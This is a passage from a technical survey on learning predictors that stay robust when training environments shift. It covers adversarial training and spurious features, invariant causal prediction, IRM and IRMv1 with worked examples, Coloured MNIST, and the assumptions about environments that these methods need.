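| Noisy copies and isotropic penalty | 8.08 | 0.904 | 1.050 | 79.6% | 72.9% |

Adversarial training produced by far the smallest Jacobian and the worst layout score on clean images. According to Rajput, this is because it suppresses sensitivity in the direction of the attack and leaves the remaining sensitivity concentrated in other directions. A change in feature scale could also contribute, since halving every feature halves the Jacobian but doesn't change the layout score.

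The layout score is weak evidence about accuracy under a shift. The clean images come from the same distribution as the training data, and the experiment does not change any spurious relation. The clean score is a poor guide to accuracy even under simple noise. The adversarially trained model had a worse clean score than the ordinary model but was 11 points more accurate on noisy images. The isotropic penalty improved the score from 1.074 to 0.904 without improving accuracy under noise. Most of these figures come from a single training run, although the Jacobian and clean score for adversarial training are averages over three runs.

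### Adversarial training and spurious features

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested more directly whether adversarial training changes a model's reliance on spurious features. Their theory starts from a linear predictor θ·X. An attacker who can move the input by a distance of up to ε can raise the absolute error from |Y − θ·X| to

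|Y − θ·X| + ε‖θ‖

where ‖θ‖ measures the size of the weights. These weights are the model's Jacobian, so adversarial training of a linear model is a form of Jacobian penalty.

The effect on spurious features depends on how the attacker's budget measures distance. Suppose a causal feature and a spurious one are almost identical in training. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, ‖θ‖ is the Euclidean length of the weights. A weight of 1 on the causal feature alone gives a length of 1, while a weight of 1/2 on each feature gives 0.71 and predicts almost as well, so training spreads the weight over both.

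In Moayeri and colleagues' model, the spurious features add no information once the causal ones are known, and ordinary training with enough data gives them no weight. Adversarial training can therefore introduce reliance on them. The isotropic penalty spreads weight in the same way, which is why it raised the weight on X1 in the running example. That happened to help because ERM had put nearly all the weight on X2.

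If the budget instead limits the change to each feature separately, ‖θ‖ is the sum of the absolute weights. Spreading the weight across features does not reduce this sum, since 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Weight shifts to the spurious feature only if that feature has a larger scale, because a smaller weight on it then has the same effect.

Moayeri and colleagues compared ordinary image classifiers with 20 adversarially trained ones, ten for each of two types of perturbation budget. One test placed objects on new backgrounds and measured how much accuracy fell when the background came from a random class instead of the object's own class. Another used Waterbirds, where 95% of the training images show land birds on land or water birds on water, and measured the gap in accuracy between images with these matching backgrounds and images with mismatched ones.

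| Test | Euclidean budget: models with a larger gap than ordinary training | Per-pixel budget: models with a larger gap than ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped backgrounds | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

There is strong evidence that models with a Euclidean budget rely more on backgrounds. Random backgrounds cut one such model's accuracy by 18.9% in relative terms, compared with 9.7% for its ordinary counterpart. With a per-pixel budget, the results are close to what we would expect by chance.

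Adversarially trained models also lost more accuracy on photographs of household objects in unusual settings than their lower accuracy on standard images would predict. They showed no such extra loss on images with added noise or blur, which leave the link between object and background intact. But the household photographs also differ in viewpoint and rotation, so backgrounds may not explain the whole loss.

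In a reply, *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) identify conditions in which adversarial training helps. They studied a linear classifier with one causal and one spurious feature and tested it on data in which the spurious feature was uninformative. Perturbations bounded separately for each feature improved accuracy when the spurious correlation in training was moderate. When the correlation was strong, these perturbations helped only if the causal feature separated the classes more clearly than the spurious one. Perturbations bounded in Euclidean norm did not consistently improve accuracy. These results fit the earlier theory, but they come from synthetic data and very small perturbations.

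Other researchers have changed the perturbation. In *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022), Xin, Wang and colleagues use one perturbation for all the images from an environment instead of one for each image. They report that this removes features that vary between environments and improves accuracy under shift. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors* (2022) gives a theoretical argument for the same idea, using a simple task with one grass environment and one desert environment. A shared perturbation can imitate what the images of an environment have in common, such as the background, but not the animals, which differ from picture to picture. This method requires knowing which environment each training image came from.

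## How do methods that compare environments find stable relationships?

In the running example, a penalty on X2 recovers the causal predictor, but the designer must already know that X2 is the spurious feature. Invariance methods are designed to identify spurious features from the differences between environments.

### Why direct causes keep their relation to the label

In a structural equation model, the joint distribution is a product with one factor per variable. Each factor gives the distribution of a variable given its direct causes. For the running example,

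P(X1, Y, X2) = P(X1) · P(Y|X1) · P(X2|Y)

*Learning Robust Models Using the Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms* (Müller, Schmier and colleagues, 2020) describes an intervention as replacing one or more of these factors while leaving the others unchanged. Suppose an intervention replaces P(X1) with Q(X1) and P(X2|Y) with Q(X2|Y). To find the new distribution of Y given X1, we first sum the new joint distribution over X2. For each value of Y, the probabilities Q(X2|Y) add to 1, so this leaves Q(X1) · P(Y|X1). Dividing by Q(X1) gives P(Y|X1), the same as before the intervention.

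By contrast, an intervention on either X1 or X2 can change the relation between Y and its effect X2. By Bayes' rule, P(Y|X2) is proportional to P(Y) · P(X2|Y). Intervening on X1 can change P(Y), which depends on the distribution of X1, and intervening on X2 can change P(X2|Y).

Causal invariance is the general property that the distribution of Y given all its direct causes stays the same under any intervention that does not change the equation for Y. Conditioning on only some of the direct causes can break this invariance. Suppose Y = X1 + W + noise, where W = k·X1 + noise. A regression of Y on X1 alone has a weight of 1 + k, which changes whenever an intervention changes k, even though X1 is a direct cause. Unmeasured causes of Y can also make the relationship unstable if their distribution differs between environments.

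However, a stable relation does not have to be causal. Müller and colleagues give the example of a noisy measurement of Y. The reading is an effect of Y, but if the measuring device works the same way in every environment, the reading predicts Y reliably and there is no reason to discard it.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned causal invariance into a statistical procedure, invariant causal prediction (ICP). In its linear version, a subset of the features is invariant if the same regression weights are correct in every environment and the remaining noise has the same distribution everywhere, independent of the features in the subset. The procedure has four steps:

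1. Choose an error rate α, such as 5%.
2. Test every subset of the features for invariance at level α, including the empty subset.
3. Keep the subsets that pass.
4. Report the features that belong to every subset kept.

One fast way to carry out the test is to fit a single regression to the pooled data, using only the features in the subset, and then compare the residuals (actual labels minus predicted ones) between environments. The subset fails if the residuals' mean or variance differs significantly between environments.

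With probability at least 1 − α, every feature that ICP reports is a direct cause of Y. In symbols, if S* is the set of direct causes and Ŝ is the reported set, then

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α

The proof starts from the fact that S* is invariant, so it passes its own test with probability at least 1 − α. When S* passes, it is one of the subsets that ICP intersects, so the result cannot contain anything outside S*. Errors in the other tests don't affect this argument, so ICP needs no correction for the number of subsets it tests.

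A variation on the running example shows the procedure at work. Keep the noise variance of Y at 10, let the variance of X1 rise from 10 in one environment to 20 in the other, and leave the equation for X2 alone. With enough data, the four subsets fare as follows:

- The empty subset fails, because the variance of Y rises from 20 to 30.
- {X2} fails, because its regression weight changes from 20/21 to 30/31.
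- {X1} passes, with a weight of 1 and a noise variance of 10 in both environments.
- {X1, X2} also passes. Neither P(Y|X1) nor P(X2|Y) has changed, so the best weights are (1/11, 10/11) in both environments.

The only feature common to {X1} and {X1, X2} is X1, the correct answer. With less data, {X2} might also pass. The intersection would then be empty, so ICP would return no features, which is uninformative but not false. ICP also returns no features when there is only one environment, because the empty subset then passes.

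*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) describes which subsets pass in the ideal case, where the environments differ enough to rule out every subset that contains an effect of Y or lacks a direct cause. The invariant subsets are then those that contain all the direct causes and no effects, direct or indirect. Features that are neither causes nor effects may be present or absent. The set of direct causes is therefore the smallest invariant subset, but seldom the only one. In the variation above, {X1, X2} passes despite containing an effect because neither environment intervenes on X2.

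ICP's error guarantee held in simulations by Peters and colleagues. They generated 1,000 datasets from each of 100 kinds of random linear model, and ICP reported a false cause at most about 5% of the time for every kind. The error rates of the six competing methods reached 40% or more. But ICP is conservative, and it found exactly the right set of causes more often than any other method for only 23 kinds of model, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, which exploits non-Gaussian noise.

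Peters and colleagues also applied ICP to gene activity in yeast, with 160 samples of ordinary yeast as one environment and strains that each lacked one gene as the other. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied more in the altered strains, so ICP rejected the empty subset. The difference between the environments was no longer significant given the activity of another gene, YPL273W, which makes YPL273W a plausible cause of YMR321C's activity.

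The proof of the guarantee requires a test that rarely rejects the set of direct causes, and such tests are hard to construct for nonlinear relations. Patel tried two natural designs at a nominal error rate of 5%, and they rejected truly invariant subsets 49% and 100% of the time.

The other obstacle is computation, because each additional feature doubles the number of subsets, and ten features already have 1,024. Peters and colleagues reduce the work by limiting the size of the subsets or by first discarding features that an ordinary regression doesn't use. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether two environments share any non-trivial invariant subset, even for linear models with exactly known covariances. A polynomial-time algorithm for this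 problem would also make it possible to solve thousands of others that computer scientists believe to be intractable, so a shortcut that always works is unlikely to exist.

### The causal subset fails in the running example

ICP requires the noise in Y to have the same distribution in every environment. In the running example, the noise variance doubles from 10 to 20, which is enough to make ICP fail.

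| Features used | Best weights, s = 10 | Best weights, s = 20 | Residual variance, s = 10 | Residual variance, s = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 20 | 40 |
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| X2 | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X1 and X2 | (0.09, 0.91) | (0.05, 0.95) | 0.909 | 0.952 |

The causal subset {X1} is the only non-empty subset with constant weights, but ICP rejects it because its residual variance doubles. With unlimited data, ICP also rejects the other subsets and reports no causes. Peters and colleagues point out that this outcome is safe because it includes no false causes.

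The outcome is worse with a realistic amount of data. With 1,000 examples from each environment, the fast residual test easily detects a doubled variance, so it rejects {X1} and the empty subset. But the residual variances for {X2} and {X1, X2} differ between environments by only a few per cent, which is usually too little to detect. Both subsets then pass, and their intersection is {X2}, so ICP reports X2 as a cause although it is an effect. Reliably rejecting {X2} would take tens of thousands of examples per environment. Violating the assumptions behind ICP's guarantee, as this example does, can therefore make ICP report a false cause as well as reduce its statistical power.

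To handle changes in the equation for Y, Peters and colleagues suggest accepting a subset of predictors if it is invariant after leaving out a few of the environments. This cannot help with two environments, because removing one leaves nothing to compare.

### Requiring only a stable mean

Under squared error, the best prediction is the mean of Y given the features, and a change in the noise variance of Y does not affect it. This suggests a weaker requirement that only this mean has to be stable.

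*Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (Fan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) applies it to subsets of features. The method adds a penalty to the squared error that is zero only if, in every environment, the residual is uncorrelated with each feature that has a non-zero weight. In the running example, a model that gives any weight to X2 is penalised because its best weights differ between the environments. Only (1, 0) and (0, 0) have zero penalty, and since (1, 0) predicts better, a large enough penalty weight selects the causal predictor. The method still has to search through subsets.

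Arjovsky and colleagues learned a representation of the measurements instead of choosing a subset of them. This helps when no single measurement corresponds to a cause. Suppose the sensors record the sum and difference of X1 and X2 instead of X1 and X2 themselves. Each recording mixes the cause with the effect, so no subset isolates X1, but a representation that averages the two recovers it. The same problem arises on a larger scale with the pixels of a photograph.

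The objective of IRM is to choose a representation Φ and a head w that

- minimise the sum over environments of R_e(w∘Φ)
- subject to w being an optimal head for Φ in every environment separately

where w∘Φ is the model that applies Φ and then w. If the constraint holds, the model is an invariant predictor. Nobody who saw data from just one of the environments could improve it by changing the head.

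For squared error, the best possible head in environment e predicts E_e[Y | Φ(X) = h], the average label among the inputs that Φ maps to h. The same is true of cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, with a label of 0 or 1. If the head can be any function, the constraint is therefore equivalent to

E_e[Y | Φ(X) = h] = E_e'[Y | Φ(X) = h]

for every pair of environments e and e' and every h that occurs in both. In the running example, Φ(X) = X1 satisfies this, because the average of Y given X1 = h is h in both environments. The doubled variance around that average makes no difference. Φ(X) = X2 does not, because the average is a different multiple of h in each environment.

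When the label has only two values, its mean determines its whole distribution, so requiring a stable mean is as strong as requiring a stable distribution. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, writes the condition for classifiers as Y ⊥ E | Φ(X), meaning that once the representation Φ(X) is known, the environment E carries no further information about the label Y. For numerical labels, analysing only the mean can miss effects on other parts of the distribution. *Invariant quantile regression for heterogeneous environments* (2026) gives the example of stock returns and trading volume, where an analysis of means found no significant causal effect but an analysis of quantiles found pronounced effects, especially in the tails.

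Arjovsky and colleagues explain why two simpler ways of using environment labels fail on the running example. The first looks for a representation whose distribution is the same in every environment, which rules out X1 because its variance doubles. The second minimises the error in the worst environment, possibly after subtracting a baseline for each environment. Under mild conditions, its solution is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the environments' errors. In the running example, a weighted average of the two environments' errors has the same solution as a single environment with s between 10 and 20, so the weight on X2 is always at least 10/11.

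### From IRM to IRMv1

The IRM objective is hard to optimise directly, because checking the constraint for any Φ means solving a separate training problem in each environment. IRMv1 replaces the constraint with a penalty that a neural network can minimise by gradient descent. Arjovsky and colleagues derive it in five steps.

A penalty replaces the constraint that the head w be optimal in every environment. The objective becomes the sum over environments of R_e(w∘Φ) + λ · D(w, Φ, e), where D measures how far w is from optimal in environment e.

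**Measure the violation of the normal equations.** For a linear head and squared error, the best head in environment e solves the normal equations

E_e[Φ(X)Φ(X)ᵀ] w = E_e[Φ(X)Y]

Using the squared distance between w and this solution as D can penalise a representation more as it gets closer to being invariant. For example, with the representation (X1, c·X2) and the head (1, 0), c controls how much of the spurious feature gets through. When c is small but not zero, the best head is (1/(s + 1), s/((s + 1)c)). Its second weight grows without limit as c approaches zero, then drops to zero at c = 0, where the representation is invariant. The squared distance grows with that weight, so gradient descent would move c away from zero.

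The squared difference D between the two sides of the normal equations avoids dividing by c. In this example, the left side is (s, cs) and the right side is (s, 2cs), so D = c²s². This penalty is smooth and falls steadily to zero as c approaches 0.

A model can reduce this penalty without becoming more invariant, by shrinking the features and scaling up the head to match. A Jacobian penalty on a representation has the same flaw. Arjovsky and colleagues prevent this by fixing the head in advance and training only the representation. In principle this loses nothing, because a flexible representation can absorb any change to the head.

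**The fixed head can even be the number 1.** The representation then becomes the whole predictor f, and the penalty only checks whether multiplying the predictions by a constant would improve them in some environment. This is enough for linear predictors with a convex loss. If v is the vector of weights, scaling it up slightly changes the risk in environment e at the rate v·∇R_e(v), where ∇R_e(v) is the gradient of that risk. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that v can be written as a linear representation with a head that is optimal in all environments if and only if v·∇R_e(v) = 0 in each of them.

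At the causal predictor, v = (1, 0), the gradient is (0, −2s). It is nonzero because putting some weight on X2 would reduce the error, but it is perpendicular to v. A representation can therefore discard X2, the direction of the gradient, and keep v. With X2 gone, no head gives a lower error than a head of 1.

**Write the penalty as a gradient.** For squared error, the derivative of R_e(w·f) with respect to w, taken at w = 1, is 2(E_e[f²] − E_e[fY]). Apart from the factor of 2, this is the difference between the two sides of the normal equations for the single feature f. But the derivative also exists for other losses, so it provides a general definition. IRMv1 minimises

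Σ_e [ R_e(f) + λ · (dR_e(w·f)/dw at w = 1)² ]

In a classifier, f is the score that the model converts into a probability. A positive derivative means shrinking all the scores would reduce the loss, so the model is overconfident in that environment.

On large datasets, training usually estimates gradients from small random batches of examples. The square of such an estimate is too large on average, because if g is the true derivative and ĝ is its estimate from a batch, the average of ĝ² is g² plus the variance of ĝ. Arjovsky and colleagues instead multiply the estimates from two separate batches drawn from the same environment. The errors in the two estimates are independent, so the average of the product is exactly g².

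In the running example, the derivative for a single data point at the causal predictor is −2·N·X1, where N is the noise in Y. Its mean is zero and its variance is 4s², or 400 and 1,600 in the two environments. With batches of 100 data points, squaring the estimates would therefore give an average penalty of 4 + 16 = 20, although the true penalty is zero. The same faulty estimate averages only about 2.9 for the ERM solution, so the penalty would favour the spurious predictor.

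### IRMv1 on the running example

For the predictor f = aX1 + bX2, the penalty is zero in an environment when E[f²] = E[fY]. From the averages in the running example, the conditions for the two training environments are

- 10a² + 20ab + 21b² = 10a + 20b
- 20a² + 40ab + 41b² = 20a + 40b

Doubling the s = 10 condition and subtracting the s = 20 condition leaves b² = 0. With b = 0, both conditions reduce to a² = a, so only (0, 0) and (1, 0) have zero penalty, and (1, 0) has the lower error. As λ grows, the best solution approaches (1, 0), the causal predictor. IRMv1 finds it from the two training environments, without data from the reversed environment or information about which feature is spurious.

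The penalty relies on a weak signal. At the ERM solution (1/16, 15/16), the derivatives are +0.586 and −0.586, so the summed penalty is about 0.69. The best multiplier for the ERM predictions is 0.985 in the s = 10 environment and 1.008 in the s = 20 environment. The causal predictor's squared errors sum to 30 across the two environments, compared with 1.9 for ERM, so λ must exceed 41 for the causal predictor to have a lower penalised total than the ERM solution.

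That is still far from enough to remove X2. The table gives the weights that minimise the IRMv1 objective for several values of λ.

| λ | Weights on (X1, X2) | Mean squared error, pooled training data | Mean squared error, reversed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.06, 0.94) | 0.94 | 73.6 |
| 100 | (0.74, 0.46) | 5.2 | 26.6 |
| 10,000 | (0.98, 0.12) | 11.9 | 12.6 |
| 1,000,000 | (1.00, 0.03) | 14.2 | 10.5 |
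| tends to infinity | (1, 0) | 15 | 10 |

Progress is slow because the two conditions describe ellipses in the plane of a and b that touch at (1, 0) instead of crossing, so a predictor can move a little way from that point while staying close to both. If a adjusts to keep the penalty as small as possible, the penalty for a weight of b on X2 is only 0.8b⁴, or 0.00008 when b = 0.1, while the reduction in training error is roughly proportional to b. Even so, with a large λ, IRMv1 gets well below an error of 20 in the reversed environment, which no isotropic Jacobian penalty can do.

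The starting point of training also matters, because the objective is not convex. With a large λ, gradient descent that begins near (0, 0) can get stuck there, since the penalty is almost zero and moving away would increase it. But the best weights move continuously from the ERM solution towards (1, 0) as λ rises. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) similarly recommends a period of ordinary training for neural networks before switching on the penalty, based on informal observations across several benchmarks.

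Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on larger versions of this problem, with ten causes and ten effects. They added hidden confounders in some versions and mixed the features together in others. IRMv1 estimated the weights more accurately than ERM and ICP in all eight set-ups, and its errors were usually orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. ICP rejected most features, including true causes. These tests favour IRMv1 because all the data came from linear equations much like those that motivated it.

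### Coloured MNIST

Coloured MNIST is a test of the same idea on images, in which the colour of a handwritten digit plays the part of X2. Arjovsky and colleagues build each example in four steps:

1. Give the image a preliminary label of 0 if the digit is between 0 and 4, and 1 if it is between 5 and 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25 to get the final label, which the model has to predict.
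3. Copy the final label to get a colour code, and flip the code with probability 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment.
4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

The digit's shape predicts the final label correctly 75% of the time in every environment. Colour predicts it correctly 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment, where the relation reverses. The label noise in step 2 makes the task difficult. Without it, a model could get every training label right from shape alone, and using colour would not improve its training accuracy.

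| Training | Accuracy, training environments | Accuracy, test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM (as IRMv1) | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

ERM relies mainly on colour. A classifier that used only colour would score 85% in training and 10% at test. Using shape as well could not raise the training score, because colour is more often right when the two disagree. ERM's training accuracy of 87.4% therefore suggests that it also memorised some of the noisy labels.

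IRMv1 loses almost 17 points of training accuracy but gains 50 points of test accuracy. It comes within about six points of the greyscale model, which cannot use colour. Later variants narrowed this gap. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) reports 72.3% for a version that searches for more informative training environments. IRMv1's invariance is only approximate. When Arjovsky and colleagues plotted the proportion of examples with label 1 against the model's score, the curves for different environments diverged at extreme scores, where there are few examples.

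These results are better evidence that good settings exist than that a practitioner could find them before deployment. Researchers using this benchmark normally choose settings such as λ with validation data from the test environment, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* acknowledges. Someone preparing for an unknown shift has no such data, and choosing by accuracy in the training environments would favour ERM by a wide margin.

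Coloured MNIST is also easier than the running example in that only the colouring changes between environments, while the label noise, the class proportions and the mix of digits stay the same. Arjovsky and colleagues note that a method that matches the distribution of the representation within each class could in principle do as well as IRM on it. Such a method would fail if the mix of digits also changed between environments, but IRM relies on the relation between shape and label, which would stay the same.

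## What must the environments provide?

IRMv1 recovers the causal predictor in the running example because the two training environments differ in a useful way. Guarantees for invariance methods generally rest on four assumptions about the environments:

- They share a labelling rule, so the average label given its direct causes is the same everywhere.
- The relationship between the spurious features and the label varies from one training environment to another.
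- There are enough distinct environments to rule out combinations of spurious features that look stable by coincidence.
- Their inputs overlap, so that similar inputs from different environments can be compared.

### A shared labelling rule

Arjovsky and colleagues call an intervention valid if it creates no causal cycles, does not change the average of Y given its direct causes, and keeps the variance around that average within a finite range. The running example meets these conditions even though the noise in Y doubles.

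If the rule changes, an invariance method may discard the cause and keep the effect. Suppose that s = 10 in both environments and X2 = Y + noise as before, but Y = X1 + noise in one and Y = −X1 + noise in the other. The IRMv1 penalty for the predictor aX1 + bX2 is then zero when

- 10a² + 20ab + 21b² = 10a + 20b
- 10a² − 20ab + 21b² = −10a + 20b

Subtracting the lower equation from the upper one gives 40ab = 20a, so either a = 0 or b = 1/2. Besides the zero predictor, the solutions are (0, 20/21) and (±0.69, 1/2), of which (0, 20/21) has the lowest error. IRMv1 therefore uses only X2, as ERM does on the same data, because the relation between X2 and Y is the stable one here. This predictor's mean squared error in the reversed environment is 77.1.

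### A spurious relationship that varies

Suppose that the original rule holds everywhere, but both environments have s = 10. The best weights on (X1, X2) are (1/11, 10/11) in each, so a representation that keeps both features has one head optimal in both environments. ERM's solution therefore satisfies the IRM constraint, and IRM selects it because no other linear predictor has a lower training error. The IRMv1 penalty is also zero at this solution, so raising λ does not change the solution. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that splitting one dataset at random has the same effect, because both halves follow the same distribution.

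Environments can also differ without revealing which feature is spurious. In the variation used above to illustrate ICP, only the variance of X1 changes, and the best weights on the two features stay at (1/11, 10/11). IRM would return these weights, which have a mean squared error of 70.3 in the reversed environment.

*What Environment Invariance Identifies* shows that identifying the direct causes of Y requires one assumption to rule out invariant feature sets that contain effects of Y, and another to rule out those that omit direct causes. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) adds the condition that spurious features must not exactly compensate for a missing cause. A missing cause is less of a problem for IRM, which picks the invariant predictor with the lowest error and so keeps any stable feature that helps.

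The size of the variation between environments determines how much data is needed. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this variation with a separation parameter γ, which in the simplest case is the largest difference between two environments in the mean of any spurious feature. When γ is zero, identifying the invariant features can be impossible even with unlimited data. When γ is above zero, in a linear Gaussian model, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to 1/γ², so halving γ quadruples that number.

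### How many environments are enough?

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a theorem for linear models with many features. They assume that

- Y = γ·Z1 + ε, where ε has mean 0 and is independent of Z1
- X = S(Z1, Z2)

Here γ is a vector of fixed weights, unrelated to Zhou and colleagues' parameter. Z1 contains the stable causes, and Z2 contains variables that may depend on Z1 and ε in any way. The matrix S mixes Z1 and Z2 into d measurements, from which some linear map can recover Z1. The representation Φ is a matrix of rank r, so it keeps r linearly independent combinations of the measurements.

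The environments are in **linear general position** of degree r if there are more than d − r + d/r of them and, for every non-zero vector x, the vectors

E_e[XXᵀ]x − E_e[Xε]

from the different environments e together span more than d − r dimensions. The theorem states that a predictor built on Φ that is invariant across such training environments is invariant across all environments that valid interventions can produce.

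To see why, let v be the weights of the invariant predictor, let u be those of the causal one, and set x = v − u. The vector above is then half the gradient of the risk at v in environment e. Because the head is optimal in every environment, Φ maps each of these gradients to zero. Φ has rank r, so the gradients span at most d − r dimensions. If x were nonzero, general position would require them to span more than d − r dimensions. So x = 0, and v is the causal predictor.

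With 100 measurements, a representation of rank 50 needs more than 52 environments, and one of rank 1 needs more than 199. Almost all sets of covariance matrices satisfy the spanning condition, but the running example does not. With r = 1 and x = (1, 0), the vector is (s, 0) for every s, so more values of s never produce a second dimension. IRMv1 still finds the causal predictor from two environments, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments.

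Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, derive an exact threshold for a classification model:

- y is 1 with a fixed probability and −1 otherwise
- z_c = y·μ_c + Gaussian noise with variance σ_c²
- z_e = y·μ_e + Gaussian noise with variance σ_e²

The learner sees a mixture x = f(z_c, z_e) that loses no information. The invariant features z_c have the same relation to y in every environment, while the d_e spurious features z_e have parameters μ_e and σ_e that depend on the environment. The learner has unlimited data from each environment.

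Suppose that f and the representation are linear. If there are more environments than spurious features (d_e), then, except in degenerate cases, every non-constant invariant predictor uses only z_c, and IRM finds the best one. If there are d_e environments or fewer, and their means μ_e are linearly independent, some invariant predictor that uses spurious features has a lower training risk than the best predictor that uses z_c alone, so IRM selects a predictor that uses spurious features.

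For example, two spurious features with noise variance 1 might have means of 3 and 1 when y = 1 in one environment, and 1 and 3 in the other. Each feature's relation to the label changes, but their sum has mean 4 and variance 2 in both environments. In this model, the best weight on a feature is twice its mean divided by its variance, so the sum has a best weight of 4 in both environments and satisfies the IRM constraint. With balanced classes, a classifier that uses the sum is correct on 99.8% of training examples. If both means change sign at deployment, it is wrong 99.8% of the time.

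A third environment in which both means are 1 exposes the problem, because the best weight on the sum there is only 2. Zhou and colleagues express the same requirement geometrically, stating that the differences between the environments' spurious means must span every spurious direction. The differences among m means span at most m − 1 dimensions, so the environments must again outnumber the spurious features. In the two-environment example, the only difference between the means is (2, −2), which leaves the sum unchanged.

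Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that an invariant predictor can ignore z_c and still beat the best z_c predictor in training. This is more likely when there are far fewer environments than spurious features, as is usual with images. *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) proposes another algorithm, for which the number of environments needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of spurious features. This result depends on specific assumptions about how the spurious features' covariances vary.

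Having enough environments does not guarantee that a fast algorithm exists. Zhou and colleagues construct problems with as few as two environments in which an exhaustive search finds the invariant feature from a moderate amount of data. Any fast algorithm for these problems would also solve a sparse-recovery problem they assume is intractable.

### Overlapping inputs

A flexible model can satisfy the IRM constraint by recognising which environment an input came from, because the constraint compares average labels only at representation values that occur in more than one environment. Suppose every input in the running example also includes a code for its environment. A nonlinear model can read the code and apply (1/11, 10/11) in one environment and (1/21, 20/21) in the other. The IRMv1 penalty is then zero, and the mean squared error is about 0.93, slightly below the 0.94 of ERM without the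 code. Deleting the code helps only if nothing else in the input reveals the environment. In medical images, for example, the scanner may leave a recognisable trace.

Rosenfeld and colleagues' nonlinear counterexample relies on a similar weakness. In high dimensions, nearly all points from a Gaussian distribution lie at about the same distance from its mean. Balls with a slightly larger radius than this, centred on the training environments' spurious means, therefore contain nearly all the training data. The representation outputs only z_c for inputs inside the balls and both z_c and z_e for inputs outside them. The head is the one ERM would choose for the full set of features.

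On the training data, this predictor is almost identical to the best invariant one, and its penalty is close to zero. With 1,000 spurious features and balls whose radius is 1.22 times the typical distance, fewer than one training input in ten trillion falls outside the balls. But if the spurious means at deployment are far from those in training, nearly every input falls outside, and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the spurious relation also reverses strongly enough, the predictor misclassifies about 97% of inputs or more.

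The counterexample proves that a bad solution with a tiny penalty exists, but not that gradient descent would find it. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that, in the nonlinear case, IRM works only when the training environments nearly cover the possible ones, and that ERM could then perform equally well. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) note that the counterexample relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them.

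### When two environments suffice

Kamath and colleagues consider families of environments controlled by a parameter θ, such as the probability in Coloured MNIST that the colour disagrees with the label. They assume the inputs and labels take finitely many values and that each probability is an analytic function of θ. An analytic function equals a power series near each point, so if it is zero on an interval, it is zero everywhere. Under these assumptions, almost any two values of θ are enough to identify all the predictors that are invariant across the whole family.

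The proof compares the average label at a given value of the representation for two choices of θ. The difference is an analytic function of the two parameters, so either it is always zero and the relationship is stable across the family, or it is zero only for exceptional pairs, which a random draw picks with probability zero. With finitely many inputs, there are only finitely many different representations, so the exceptional pairs for all of them combined still have probability zero.

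This is why the result is compatible with Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold. Continuous features can be combined in infinitely many ways, so some combination may fit a small set of environments by coincidence, as the sum did above. Kamath and colleagues' guarantee for continuous inputs requires a whole range of environments. Their general result for the fixed head of IRMv1 requires this even when the inputs are finite, although any two environments suffice in their simplified version of Coloured MNIST.

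The guarantee also depends on deployment following the pattern seen in training. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of environments, indexed by θ from 0 to 1, whose probabilities are continuous but not analytic in θ. Even with data from every environment with θ below 1/4, a learner cannot identify the predictors that are invariant over the remaining environments, because the family changes direction beyond that point.

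### How much data does IRM need compared with ERM?

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares how many examples ERM and IRM need. Its bounds do not show that IRM needs fewer examples when both methods approach the same predictor. But IRM can approach the right predictor in cases where ERM does not.

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) and IRM approach the same predictor under covariate shift, when the distribution of inputs changes but P(Y|X) does not. Keeping every feature then satisfies the IRM constraint, and for large model classes the bounds on how many examples each method needs are nearly equal. But if the input contains effects of the label, or if a hidden confounder influences both, ERM can remain biased even with unlimited data. In linear and polynomial models, IRM gets within a distance r of the desired weights given a number of examples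 proportional to 1/r⁴, so halving r multiplies that number by 16.

The number of environments is the more serious obstacle. For a polynomial model of degree p with n inputs, the theory requires a number of environments that grows like nᵖ. A quadratic model with 100 inputs would need on the order of 10,000 environments.

Ahuja and colleagues tested these predictions on variants of Coloured MNIST with 1,000 to 60,000 training images. In one variant, selective sampling linked colour to the label without changing P(Y|X), and neither IRM nor ERM was clearly better. IRM did better in the three variants where colour depended on the label, on a hidden confounder or on both. With the confounder alone, however, IRM's test error was 45%, only slightly better than guessing, while ERM's was 70%.

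### A controlled test on text

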